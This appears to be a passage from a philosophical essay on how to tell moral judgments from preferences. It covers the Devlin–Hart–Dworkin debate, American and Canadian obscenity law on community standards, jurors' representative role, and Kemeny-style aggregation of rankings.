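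A later survey in the series asked 267 people to divide 100 points among different ways of programming the car. They did this three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars having it, and how likely they would be to buy a car that had it. The program that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. Because the medians for morality and purchase differ, at least some participants must have given the program different scores on those two questions.

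In another of the surveys, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, sometimes a family member. They still tended to approve of the sacrifice. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative and 50 for one that would protect them.

These people were answering an online survey, not buying cars, and it is easy to say in a survey that one would sacrifice oneself for ten strangers. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports on students who faced a real choice, though a small one. Each student assigned one of two tasks to herself and the other to a participant she would not meet. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The students were told that the other participant would think chance had decided. Across this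 and later studies in the series, roughly 70 to 80 percent of students took the better task themselves, but fewer than 10 percent said afterwards that doing so was the most moral choice.

In one version, the researchers gave students a coin and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. With a fair coin, at least nine of ten flips would favor the student about 1 percent of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so some students presumably disliked the result and ignored or reinterpreted it. They appear to have accepted that a coin was the fair way to decide but to have wanted the raffle tickets more.

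Both sets of experiments make it hard to maintain that moral opinions are just preferences. They show less clearly whether people want things they judge impermissible. A participant can think that the self-sacrificing car is more moral and also that parents may buy a car that protects their children. If she wants the protective car, she wants something she judges second best but not wrong. The students who took the better task may also have thought their choice was permissible, even if it was not the most moral one. The best evidence that people wanted what they judged wrong comes from the students who ignored the coin, but there were only a handful of them.

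### When a reported judgment is only a dislike

People can also report a judgment when all they have is a wish. A neighbor who learns that a jury will ask about community standards has a motive to call a bookshop indecent rather than say she would prefer a bakery. In a Denver licensing hearing, a resident who thinks alcohol is evil has reason to do the reverse and present her moral judgment as a preference about parking. Neither has to be lying, since many people would find it hard to separate their disgust from their moral opinion.

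Devlin thought that the law could rely on disgust, up to a point. He was responding to the 1957 Wolfenden Report, in which a British government committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the law to protect that morality, much as it uses the law of treason to protect the government. He therefore needed a way to identify society's moral judgments. He said that a majority opinion was not enough, but that unanimity was too much to require.

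Devlin identified society's moral judgments by appealing to the reasonable man of English law, whom he preferred to call "the man in the jury box." In his view, a moral judgment belongs to society if any twelve people picked at random might be expected to reach it unanimously after discussion. He acknowledged that a reasonable man is not the same as a rational one. Nobody expects the reasonable man to reason about anything, and his judgment "may be largely a matter of feeling."

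Devlin said that it is not nearly enough for a majority to dislike a practice, because there must be real reprobation. He wanted people to consider the practice calmly and judge deliberately that it injures society before they refused to tolerate it. But he took strong feeling as the sign of such a judgment, in particular disgust that is "deeply felt and not manufactured." Strength of feeling is a poor way to tell dislike from moral judgment. A man can find raw oysters revolting without having any moral objection to people who eat them, and an accountant can think tax evasion quite wrong without feeling strongly about it.

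Devlin could have answered with his own definition of a moral judgment. Leaving aside judgments that people attribute to God, he took it to be a feeling that no decent person could act differently without admitting to being in the wrong. The man who hates oysters does not have that feeling. Jurors who report disgust have not yet said whether they have it, so someone needs to ask them.

H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had failed to distinguish conventional morality, the moral opinions a group actually holds, from critical morality, the moral opinions people can reasonably defend. Conventional morality may rest on ignorance or prejudice, and Hart did not see why society should have a right to enforce it when it does. He also denied that every act most people found deeply immoral threatened society's survival, and complained that Devlin had offered no argument that it did. Devlin answered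 in a footnote that he meant only that any such act is *capable* of threatening society, just as any subversive act is.

In *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, Lacey (2022) reports that most criminal law theorists in the 1960s thought Hart had clearly won. But when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, she writes, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better of the argument. They mostly disagreed about what a state may punish. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a more useful reply for someone trying to find a community's standard.

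### Dworkin's test for a moral position

Dworkin (1966), in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals*, accused Devlin of a sleight of hand. Devlin first treats public outrage as something that must be present before the legislature may consider a law. By the end of his argument, he treats it as sufficient by itself and asks for no other evidence that the condemned practice threatens anything. But Dworkin had some sympathy with the idea that a community's morality should count in a democracy. He thought Devlin's mistake was in "his idea of what counts as the community's morality."

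Dworkin instead proposes asking people for their reasons and disregarding certain kinds. The legal philosopher Stephen Guest (2014), in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*, describes this as a sieve that separates mere expressions of feeling from genuine moral positions. The Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* lists the four kinds of reason Dworkin excludes. The first is prejudice, such as the belief that members of some group deserve less respect whatever they have done as individuals. The second is a purely emotional reaction. Dworkin accepts strong feelings but expects a moral position to justify them, and someone who can say only that a thing makes him sick may just have a phobia. The third is rationalization, by which Dworkin means implausible factual claims based on evidence so weak that the speaker would never accept it on another subject. The fourth is parroting,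 where the speaker can say only that everyone thinks so.

Dworkin also requires a person who gives an acceptable reason to be sincere and consistent. He allows someone to condemn homosexuality because the Bible does. But if that person never reads the Bible, or ignores its other prohibitions and cannot explain why he treats them differently, one may doubt that the Bible is his reason.

An official who used this test at the nightclub hearing would set aside the man who said that the sight of drunk people turned his stomach, and listen carefully to the woman who thought that selling alcohol was wrong and could explain why. Denver's rule requires nearly the opposite, since it lets the man's distaste count toward the desires of the neighborhood but not the woman's principle. The test suits a question about what residents judge, while Denver's rule suits one about what they want.

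Dworkin's test is hard to use for sorting judgments from preferences because a bad judgment is still a judgment. Guest, borrowing an example from Hart, cites the emperor Justinian's claim that homosexuality was wrong because it caused earthquakes. Guest denies that this was a moral position, since no evidence could have supported it. But Justinian was claiming that something was true, and he was mistaken, like the person who calculated that 121 × 11 is 1,321. If he really believed it, he was not just expressing a dislike. The same is true of many prejudiced people, who sincerely believe false things about other groups.

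Dworkin disregards emotional reactions and parroting, which mostly excludes people who have not made a moral judgment of their own. His other two exclusions, prejudice and rationalization, also exclude people who have made one badly. A court might have good reason to ignore both groups. But a court that ignores a sincere judgment because its grounds are terrible is no longer just finding out what the community's members think.

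### Whether the examiner's own morality gets in

The test would be of little use if the person applying it could fail everyone she disagreed with. That risk depends on what she is checking for. To detect parroting, she only has to ask for a reason other than "everyone thinks so," which requires no moral views of her own. She still needs some care because, as Guest says, people learn their morals from others, and some religious believers accept an authority on principle.

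Identifying a rationalization takes more judgment, but mostly about facts. If a resident says that nightclubs cause earthquakes, the examiner can ask whether the resident would accept similar evidence about anything else. A resident who says that clubs ruin marriages is a harder case, because he may be exaggerating a real effect, and an examiner who likes clubs may be quick to call the claim a rationalization.

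Emotional reactions are hard to rule out by asking for reasons, because people eventually run out of reasons. Devlin supposed that hardly anyone could fail to be disgusted by deliberate cruelty to animals. Most people would say such cruelty is wrong because it makes animals suffer for no good purpose. If asked why that matters, many could add only that it obviously does. An examiner who shares their view will probably stop asking and pass them. But if a man says that public nudity degrades people, and can add only that it obviously does, the same examiner may keep asking until he fails if she doesn't share his view, perhaps without noticing that she has held him to a different standard.

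Prejudice is the hardest of the four, because calling a view prejudiced is a moral claim that it relies on considerations that should not count. Guest accepts that people will disagree about what is prejudiced, and gives positive discrimination as an example. Dworkin's formula, quoted in the Harvard Political Review, is that prejudices rely on "considerations our conventions exclude." This lets the examiner use the community's conventions instead of her own conscience. But if the aim is to discover the community's standard, the procedure becomes circular, because she would need to know a good part of the community's morality before she could tell whose opinions to include. It is also doubtful that the conventions of England in 1959, which Devlin described as generally abhorring homosexuality, excluded the prejudice Dworkin had in mind.

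The examiner could test only for consistency, holding people to principles they accept. If a resident objects to the club because it will keep children awake, the examiner can ask whether he also objects to the church bells. This brings in very little of her own morality. But a bigot would pass the test if he applied his contempt for a group evenly and would accept the same treatment if he belonged to it. To exclude him, she has to rely on the moral view that contempt for that group is a bad reason. I doubt any version of the test could exclude him without relying on a moral view.

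The result also depends on whom she examines. Dworkin developed the test for people who condemn something, but people can permit things for bad reasons too. Suppose 55 of 100 residents judge a film impermissible and 45 judge it permissible. The examiner questions the 55 and excludes 12 who are parroting or merely disgusted, so the film is now permissible by 45 to 43. Then she questions the other 45 and finds 6 who are repeating what a friend told them or who approve of the film because they dislike the people who complain about it. If she excludes them too, the film is impermissible by 43 to 39. She might defend questioning only the people who condemn the film by arguing that anyone who wants to restrict others owes them a reason. That is a respectable liberal view, but it is a moral principle about who should bear the burden of proof, and some of the 55 would reject it.

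## What the law means by a community standard

In an American obscenity trial, the judge tells the jurors to apply the standards of their community and leaves them to work out whose opinions count and how to combine them. The judge does not sort residents' reasons as Dworkin proposed. The instruction to apply community standards developed over about sixty years, and judges first wanted it for a fairly narrow purpose, which was to stop the most easily corrupted reader from setting the limit for everyone else.

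### From the most susceptible reader to the average one

In the late nineteenth century, American courts adopted the obscenity test from *Regina v. Hicklin*, an English case of 1868. Local authorities had seized copies of an anti-Catholic pamphlet that quoted Catholic theologians. The court asked whether the pamphlet tended to "deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to such influences. Under this test, a judge could condemn a work because a single passage might corrupt a few vulnerable readers, whatever the author's purpose.

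In *United States v. Kennerley* (1913), the government prosecuted a New York publisher over a novel. Judge Learned Hand let the case go to a jury because two pages of the book might be obscene under the *Hicklin* rule, but he criticized the rule itself. Miller traces the idea of community standards to this opinion and quotes Hand's complaint that the rule would reduce the treatment of sex to "the standard of a child's library." Hand suggested that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame" in a given community. A jury would find that point in each case, as juries already did in negligence cases.

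Hand also wrote of the "average conscience of the time," which doesn't fit very well with a compromise, because people compromise between things they want but use their conscience to judge what is right. So the opinion usually credited with inventing community standards describes them as something like both a settlement between preferences and a shared judgment.

The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Roth v. United States* (1957). It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but it rejected *Hicklin* as too restrictive. Jurors were to ask whether the dominant theme of the material, taken as a whole, would appeal to the average person's "prurient interest," roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The Court approved a jury instruction to consider the whole community, including "the religious and the irreligious," and to ask whether the work offended its "common conscience."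 The instruction did not cover cases in which these groups disagreed about what was offensive.

### The three parts of the *Miller* test

For the next sixteen years, no majority of the U.S. Supreme Court could agree on a definition of obscenity. From 1967 the justices overturned convictions whenever at least five of them thought the material was protected, even if each used a different test, and they decided 31 cases this way. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that this turned the Court into a board of censors for fifty states, and he tried to end the practice with his majority opinion in *Miller v. California* (1973).

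The defendant had mailed out brochures advertising illustrated sex books. Five of them arrived in an envelope at a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. They had not asked for the brochures, and they complained to the police. Under Burger's opinion, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Whose standard applies? |
|---|---|
| As a whole, the work appeals to the prurient interest | The average person's, applying contemporary community standards |
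| It presents sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way | The community's |
| As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A reasonable person's, wherever that person lives |

The test mentions community standards only in the condition about prurient appeal, but Burger treated both prurience and offensiveness as "essentially questions of fact" that jurors could answer by local standards. He thought the country was too large and varied for a single national answer, and that the Constitution did not require people in Maine or Mississippi to accept what people tolerated in Las Vegas or New York.

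The entry for value comes from a later case, *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). The trial judges had told jurors to apply a statewide community standard to all three conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because a work's value does not depend on how accepted it is in a particular place. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. The Court added in a footnote that a minority's belief in a work's value may be enough to meet this standard. The majority also said that the Court in *Miller* had left community standards out of this condition by "deliberate choice."

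Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but doubted that artistic value has an objective answer, because accomplished people had found literature in Dada and art in a copy of a soup can. On his view, a finding about artistic value is more like a preference than a factual report, whereas the majority's rule makes sense only if jurors can be wrong about value.

Jurors decide whether a work meets the three conditions, and the law itself makes a work that meets them punishable. None of the conditions requires jurors to judge directly whether anyone may sell or show the work. Offensiveness comes closest to such a judgment, because jurors must compare the work with what people accept in descriptions of sex. Prurience is about the kind of interest the work arouses, and a juror could find a film prurient without thinking that anyone should ban it. Alan Miller acknowledges that his model simplifies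 the doctrine by having each person sort works into obscene and not obscene.

### Tolerance, taste and majority opinion

Canada's Supreme Court distinguished a community standard from a majority preference in *Towne Cinema Theatres v. The Queen* (1985). An Edmonton cinema had shown *Dracula Sucks*, a pornographic vampire film, and a trial judge had convicted the company of obscenity. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that the standard concerned tolerance, not taste. He said judges should ask what Canadians would not tolerate other Canadians seeing, rather than what Canadians think is right for themselves to see.

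Suppose that 80 of a town's 100 adults would never want to watch a certain film, and 30 of those 80 also would not tolerate anyone else watching it. The film would lose a poll about taste by 80 to 20 but win a poll about tolerance by 70 to 30, because 50 of the people who don't want to watch it would tolerate others doing so.

Dickson's question excludes people's preferences about what they view themselves, but not their preferences about what others view. Sen's Mr A might well say that he cannot tolerate Ms B reading her book when he only wishes she wouldn't. To get a permissibility judgment from him, a court would have to ask whether he thinks she is entitled to read it.

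American judicial opinions are less careful about this. In *Miller*, Burger defended local standards by saying that people in different states "vary in their tastes and attitudes." Differences in taste are a natural argument for leaving decisions to local people, but a strange reason to let local jurors find facts.

It is harder to separate a community standard from a majority's *judgment*, since the obvious way to learn what a community judges is to ask what most of its members judge. The obscenity case that comes closest to testing this distinction is *Smith v. United States* (1977). A man had mailed sexual material within Iowa when state law punished distributing such material only to minors, and federal prosecutors charged him under the federal mail statute. The U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the state law as evidence of the community's standards, but that the law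 did not settle what those standards were. A legislature could not fix the community standard for a federal jury, just as it could not fix a single definition of what is reasonable.

*Smith* shows that a vote by the people's representatives is not the community standard, but it does not quite show the same about the people's own judgments. Iowa's legislators might have thought the material unacceptable and still decided that prosecuting people for selling it to adults was a waste of money. If a perfect survey had found that 60 percent of Iowans judged the material acceptable, the opinion would not have settled whether jurors had to acquit. The justices rejected majority judgment much more plainly in *Pope*, but only on the question of value, where community standards do not apply.

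### Common practice

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about negligence at sea, Hand rejected the common view that a standard describes what everyone does. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could say it had done what most of its competitors did.

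Hand, by then an appeals judge, held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and courts must in the end say what is required. Common practice is therefore evidence of the standard, and sometimes very good evidence, but it cannot be the standard itself, because then nobody could criticize a practice that everyone followed.

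Hand's decision does not mean that tug owners' customs clashed with the community's judgment. Tug owners are a small part of any community, and most people on shore might have expected a tug to carry a radio. But Hand did not rely on their views. He left the final decision to the courts, whereas in 1913 he had wanted a jury to find the "social sense of what is right."

The obscenity cases treat practice in much the same way. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the defendants wanted to show the jury comparable materials sold at newsstands. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal, partly because the availability of similar material does not necessarily prove that a work is not obscene. A shop may sell a magazine because the neighbors accept it or because they have not noticed it. Likewise, a magazine's absence from the shops does not prove that people condemn it, since there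 may be no demand for it.

### The average attitude

Burger explained in *Miller* that the words "average person" were there to make jurors judge a work by its impact on an average person instead of on a "particularly susceptible or sensitive person" or a totally insensitive one. This explanation doesn't require jurors to take an average of everyone's attitudes, although the words suggest that they should.

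In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), a man convicted of mailing obscene material complained that the trial judge had included children and sensitive people in the community whose standard the jurors applied. According to Caesa's *First Amendment; Freedom of Speech; Obscenity; Pinkus v. United States* (1979), the Court excluded children but allowed jurors to count sensitive people because they are part of the community. The same reasoning applies to insensitive adults. Jurors therefore consider every adult's view, but no sensitive or insensitive group decides the outcome alone.

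The Court excluded children because a jury that counted them might reach "a much lower 'average.'" Suppose four adults score 2, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10 for tolerance, and a film is acceptable to anyone who scores at least 5. The adults' average is 24 / 4 = 6, so the film passes. If two children with scores of 0 join them, the average falls to 24 / 6 = 4 and the film fails, even though no adult has changed their mind.

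In 1990 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew, described the community standard as coming from "the aggregation or average of everyone's attitudes." Alan Miller points out that it is unclear whether "average" means an arithmetical mean or just some way of combining opinions. The law professor Bret Boyce, whom Miller quotes, objects that an average requires a single scale from the least tolerant person to the most tolerant, and that no such scale exists. One resident may accept nudity but object to violent sex scenes, while another accepts the violence but objects to nudity, so neither is more tolerant than the other.

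Even with a scale, an average attitude would be an odd kind of collective judgment. If half the residents scored 0 and half scored 10, no resident would hold the average attitude of 5. An average also changes with the strength of people's feelings. In the example, if the adult who scores 6 became angrier and dropped to 1, the average would fall to 4.75 and the film would fail. If the adult who scores 2 dropped to 0, the average would fall to 5.5, even though his verdict on the film, and therefore the count of verdicts, would not change.

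### Moral truth, and why Canada turned to harm

Whether a juror has correctly identified the community's standard is a separate question from whether that standard is morally right. If *Miller* had required jurors to decide what is morally permissible to show, the same film could have been acceptable in Las Vegas and unacceptable in Maine only if the circumstances differed. They may differ, since people walking through Las Vegas have a fair idea of what they will see. But Burger appealed to differences in people's attitudes, so he was not treating local standards as several attempts to find one moral truth.

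In *Towne Cinema*, Dickson warned more explicitly that a community may tolerate harmful publications because no society is perfect. Canadian law could therefore condemn material that most people tolerated if, for example, it degraded the people it portrayed. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Canadian court combined tolerance and harm by telling judges to estimate what the community would tolerate others being exposed to, based on the harm that might result.

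In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), the Supreme Court went further. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a private club in Montreal where couples and single people met for group sex on the third floor, behind a door marked private and fitted with a coded lock. Staff interviewed people before admitting them as members. Prosecutors charged Labaye with keeping a place for acts of indecency, which courts had judged by the same standard of tolerance as obscenity. The Court set aside his conviction by seven votes to two.

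Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for abandoning the old test. It was unclear who "the community" was in a society whose members disagree so much. Judges also had no objective way to learn what the community would tolerate when it had never considered the conduct in question. In practice, she thought, witnesses, judges and jurors had often relied on their personal views instead.

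She replaced it with a test of harm. Prosecutors must prove that the conduct harms people or society, or creates a significant risk of doing so, in a way that threatens a value endorsed in the Constitution or a similar fundamental law. They must also prove that the harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. The harm might be exposing an unwilling public to the sight of sex, making antisocial behavior more likely, or injuring the participants. The majority found no evidence of any such harm at Labaye's club.

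The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had broken with precedent and left too little room for social morality. They would have kept the standard of tolerance, with harm as one factor in applying it.

The harm test gives a court something definite to look for. Witnesses can say whether anyone at the club was injured or took part under pressure, but very few can say what 32 million Canadians would tolerate behind a locked door. Judges no longer have to attribute their answer to the public, but they still have to decide how much harm is incompatible with a properly functioning society, and their own views could influence that decision just as they influenced the old one.

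### What a juror is asked

American jurors still have to answer on the public's behalf. In Kornhauser and Sager's model of this kind of task, which they call representation, an active group, usually a small one, tries to reach the result that a larger reference group would have reached. Their example is a film company that cannot choose between two endings and shows both to test audiences. The company cares about the test audiences only because they may resemble the national audience.

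A company testing two endings on a group of viewers can ask each viewer which ending she likes better and assume that the country will divide in roughly the same way, or it can ask which ending she thinks most people will like. The same choice arises with judgments. A juror could say whether *she* finds a film patently offensive or whether she thinks the community does. The second answer expresses a second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe or judge.

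The trial judge in *United States v. Pinkus* told jurors not to decide on the basis of their "personal opinion" but to use the standard of a "hypothetical average person in the community." Jurors therefore had to estimate what that person would think. Suppose a juror sees nothing wrong with a film but is sure that most of her neighbors would find it patently offensive. Under the instruction, she should find that the film is patently offensive. This would not misrepresent her own opinion, because the judge did not ask for it.

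Kornhauser and Sager judge a representative group by its "fit," or how closely its results match those of the reference group. Fit is a real problem if jurors give their own opinions. Imagine a community in which 60 percent of adults find a film patently offensive, and twelve jurors drawn from it at random. More than half of the jurors will share the majority's opinion about 67 percent of the time. They will split evenly about 18 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases, about 16 percent, more than half of them will hold the minority opinion. (The figures add to 101 because of rounding.)

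Criminal juries generally have to be unanimous, which makes the choice of question matter even more. If each juror has a 60 percent chance of sharing the majority's opinion, the chance that all twelve start out sharing it is 0.6¹², or about 0.2 percent. Jurors who gave their own opinions would therefore nearly always have to persuade someone or fail to reach a verdict. Jurors who estimated the community's opinion could all agree at once that most of the community finds the film offensive, even if five of them did not. A unanimous verdict would then show that the jurors agreed about what their neighbors think, but not that they all found the film offensive.

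Kornhauser and Sager treat jurors who estimate community views like any other group that makes judgments. In obscenity cases, however, jurors need more than a correct estimate of those views. Two jurors might agree that the community divides 60 to 40 against a film and still disagree about whether the community's *standard* condemns it, because one thinks a bare majority is enough and the other expects something closer to a consensus. The instruction to imagine an average person does not specify which threshold is correct. Jurors who follow it estimate opinions and choose a rule for combining them in one step, usually without noticing that they have chosen a rule.

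### A juror with a minority view

Many criminal laws contain moral terms but don't mention a community. The law professor Youngjae Lee, in *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* (2018), asks what a juror should do with them. One of his examples is based on the case of Adrian Peterson, a professional football player whom Texas charged with injuring his four-year-old son by beating him with a tree branch. Texas law allows a parent to use force if the parent "reasonably believes the force is necessary to discipline the child."

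Peterson pleaded no contest to a lesser charge, so no jury had to apply these words to him. Lee imagines two jurors in a case like his. They agree about what happened, but one thinks the parent's belief was reasonable and the other does not. The first juror's view of corporal punishment is widespread in the community, while the second juror's is a minority view. Lee asks whether the second juror should vote according to the majority's view or her own.

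People who want jurors to apply the majority's view often call the jury the community's conscience, representative, or fiduciary (someone who must act on another's behalf). Lee replies that these descriptions either are too vague to imply that jurors must reproduce the community's opinion or conflict with jurors' duty to decide fairly and accurately. He also considers more direct arguments. Punishment expresses a community's condemnation, so perhaps the community should decide what to condemn. In a democracy, the public's values should arguably prevail over one juror's. A parent who does what most of his neighbors would do may also have had no fair warning that it was a crime, and may seem less blameworthy.

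Lee concludes that jurors should nevertheless vote as individuals. Legislators use vague words such as "reasonable" and leave jurors to decide what they mean in particular cases, and jurors do this better when they bring different points of view. He contrasts them with contestants on *Family Feud*, a game show in which players try to guess the most popular answers to a survey. If jurors were playing that game, a juror who thought that beating children was wrong could contribute only her guess about how many people disagreed with her. Nobody would have to defend the majority's view, because its popularity would be enough reason to adopt it.

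This is persuasive about the word "reasonably," but the worry about fair warning is hard to dismiss in Lee's example. The juror with the minority view would convict a parent for doing something that most people around him consider reasonable. A juror more lenient than her neighbors would not surprise a parent in this way. The law could therefore let jurors be more lenient than the community but not harsher, though a defender of that rule would have to explain why the child's interests deserve less protection when the community is tolerant.

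The juror can also use the majority's opinion less drastically, as a reason to check her own judgment. She can ask whether most people know something about raising children that she does not. If she still thinks the parent's belief was unreasonable, she can vote that way, having taken the majority's opinion into account.

A juror in an obscenity case has less freedom. Under the *Miller* test, she must judge prurience and offensiveness by the community's standards, so she misapplies the test if she votes purely on her own moral views. Under *Pope*, however, she judges value by the standard of a reasonable person, which puts her in much the same position as the juror in the beating case. A single obscenity verdict may therefore require her to estimate her neighbors' standards on prurience and offensiveness but disregard what most of them think about value.

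### The law in 2026

The *Miller* test is still the constitutional definition of obscenity. The U.S. Supreme Court restated it in full, including the phrase about contemporary community standards, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The case concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual material harmful to minors. At least 21 other states had similar laws. The justices upheld the Texas law by six votes to three, reasoning that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally.

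The opinion also gives a version of the test for minors. A state may keep minors from works that appeal to their prurient interest under contemporary community standards, are patently offensive for them, and lack serious value for them. Jurors then have to think about a different audience, but the community whose standards count presumably still consists of adults, so jurors would be asking what adults consider unfit for a child.

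The *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) would remove community standards from one part of federal law. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the bill on May 8, 2025. In a summary of the bill, his office asks which community's standards should apply on the internet. The question is reasonable, since a website reaches Maine and Las Vegas at the same moment. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court ruled that reliance on community standards was not by itself enough reason to strike down a federal internet law.

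The text of Sen. Mike Lee's bill leaves out the average person, community standards and patent offensiveness. It covers pictures, films and other visual depictions that appeal to a prurient interest, lack serious value, and show sexual acts or lewd nudity with "the objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify" someone's sexual desires. His office's announcement, *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States* (2025), says the bill ends dependence on "ever-changing and elusive public opinion." Jurors would still have to decide what counts as prurient, and without a reference to the average person they would have even less guidance about whose reactions to imagine.

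The bill is also narrower than a new federal definition of obscenity would be, because it would amend only the Communications Act of 1934. It would not change state obscenity laws or the separate federal law on mailing obscene material. It would, however, extend the Act's ban on transmitting obscenity by removing the requirement that the sender intend to abuse, threaten or harass someone.

Like *Labaye*, the bill responds to the difficulty of knowing what a community thinks by removing that question from the legal test, but it would have nearly the opposite effect. The Canadian court protected conduct that many people might not tolerate, because it required proof of serious harm. The bill would replace offensiveness with an intent to arouse, so it would cover films that most people in a town might accept. Applying it to those films could be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot overrule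 the *Miller* test by statute. Anyone convicted over a film that was not patently offensive by local standards could argue that the First Amendment protected it, and the Supreme Court would have to reject that argument or strike down part of the law.

Congress may never pass a law that puts the matter before the Court. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and its companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025), went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, tracks the bill on its page *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act of 2025* and lists the bill's introduction as the latest action. Two earlier attempts, the U.S. Senate's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022) and the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2024), also stopped in committee. The current bills will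 lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

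## Why judgments and preferences call for different rules of combination

An obscenity juror who has estimated her neighbors' opinions still has to combine them, and the right way to do so depends on whether those opinions are judgments or preferences, even when the two look identical on a ballot. Rabinowicz argues this using rankings, in which each person lists some options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

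Suppose the nightclub's owner could build on Mill Street or Station Road, and the town's 100 adults rank the two sites. Ten rank Mill Street first, and the other 90 rank the sites equally. If people ranked the sites by what they want, ten want the club on Mill Street and 90 don't mind where it goes. If they ranked them by which is better for everyone, ten think Mill Street is better, and 90 have considered the traffic and noise and concluded that the sites are equally good.

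In the first case, the town should prefer Mill Street, which would please ten people and disappoint nobody. In the second case, it would be strange to say the town considers Mill Street the better site, because 90 percent of its adults think it isn't.

### Two conditions that suit preferences

The Pareto condition is the axiom that if everyone ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, and some people rank *a* higher, then the group must rank *a* higher. Rabinowicz gives two reasons to accept it for preferences. First, choosing *a* over *b* satisfies some people's preferences without frustrating anyone's. Second, if people are better off to the extent that they get what they want, choosing *a* also increases the group's total welfare.

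A related axiom, which Rabinowicz calls Indifference, requires the group's ranking to stay the same if we remove the people who rank all the options equally, as long as somebody is left. This also seems right for preferences. The 90 residents who don't mind where the club goes are content with either site, so the town can leave the choice to the other ten.

Neither axiom suits judgments about value. "I don't mind" is compatible with someone else's wish for Mill Street, but "the sites are equally good" contradicts the claim that Mill Street is better. The 90 residents who judge the sites equally good have answered the question, and their answer deserves as much weight as any other. Yet the Pareto condition would let ten people outvote them, and Indifference would not count them at all.

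The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that the Pareto condition is right even for preferences. He argued that a group that prefers *a* to *b* should be willing to give something up to get *a*, but that it is hard to see why a town should do so when nearly everyone is indifferent. Rabinowicz replies that the town has a reason to make a sacrifice, but only a small one. If Mill Street is worth $20 to each of the ten, the town might spend up to $200 to put the club there.

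However, people may rank two options equally because they cannot tell which is better. If most of the 90 had never seen either site, their ballots would reflect ignorance, and the town could reasonably rely on the ten who had visited. Rabinowicz notes that people can withhold judgment when the evidence is inconclusive, but that it is less clear whether they can withhold a preference. A ballot about value therefore needs separate boxes for "equally good" and "I can't say," and the argument against dropping people applies only to those who tick "equally good."

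### Finding the closest ranking

These intuitions fit a general method for combining judgments. Arrow showed that some attractive axioms for combining preferences conflict, and later theorists found similar conflicts for judgments. Rabinowicz suggests starting from a goal instead of axioms, which is to find the collective ranking with the smallest average distance from the individual rankings.

This method, called distance minimization, requires a way to measure how far apart two rankings are. The best-known measure comes from the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed the method for preferences in 1959. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, describe how the measure works when people may rank options as tied. For each pair of options, two rankings are 0 apart if they agree, 1 apart if only one of them ties the options, and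 2 apart if they put the options in opposite orders. The distance between the rankings is the sum of these numbers over all pairs. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance, and therefore the smallest average distance, from the individual rankings.

For the two sites, the calculation is short:

| Possible collective ranking | Distance from each of the 10 | Distance from each of the 90 | Average distance |
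|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street is better | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The sites are equally good | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Station Road is better | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

Kemeny's rule therefore ranks the sites equally, which violates the Pareto condition. It also violates Indifference, because removing the 90 people who ranked the sites equally changes the result. Only the ten supporters of Mill Street then remain, and the rule puts Mill Street first because that ranking is at distance 0 from all of theirs.

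Rabinowicz proves that when there are only two options and most people rank them equally, "equal" beats "*a* above *b*" under any measure of distance. Suppose that *m* out of *n* people rank *a* above *b*, the rest rank them equally, and the distance between these two rankings is *k*. The *m* people are at distance 0 from "*a* above *b*" and the other *n* − *m* are at distance *k*, and for "equal" it is the other way round. So:

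average distance of "*a* above *b*" = (*n* − *m*)*k* / *n*

average distance of "equal" = *mk* / *n*

Since *k* is greater than zero, "equal" is closer whenever *m* is less than *n* − *m*, that is, whenever fewer than half the people rank *a* above *b*. The proof assumes only that identical rankings are at distance zero, that different ones are a positive distance apart, and that the distance is the same in both directions. The method therefore fails for preferences under any such measure, even if the distances are squared to penalize large disagreements more heavily.

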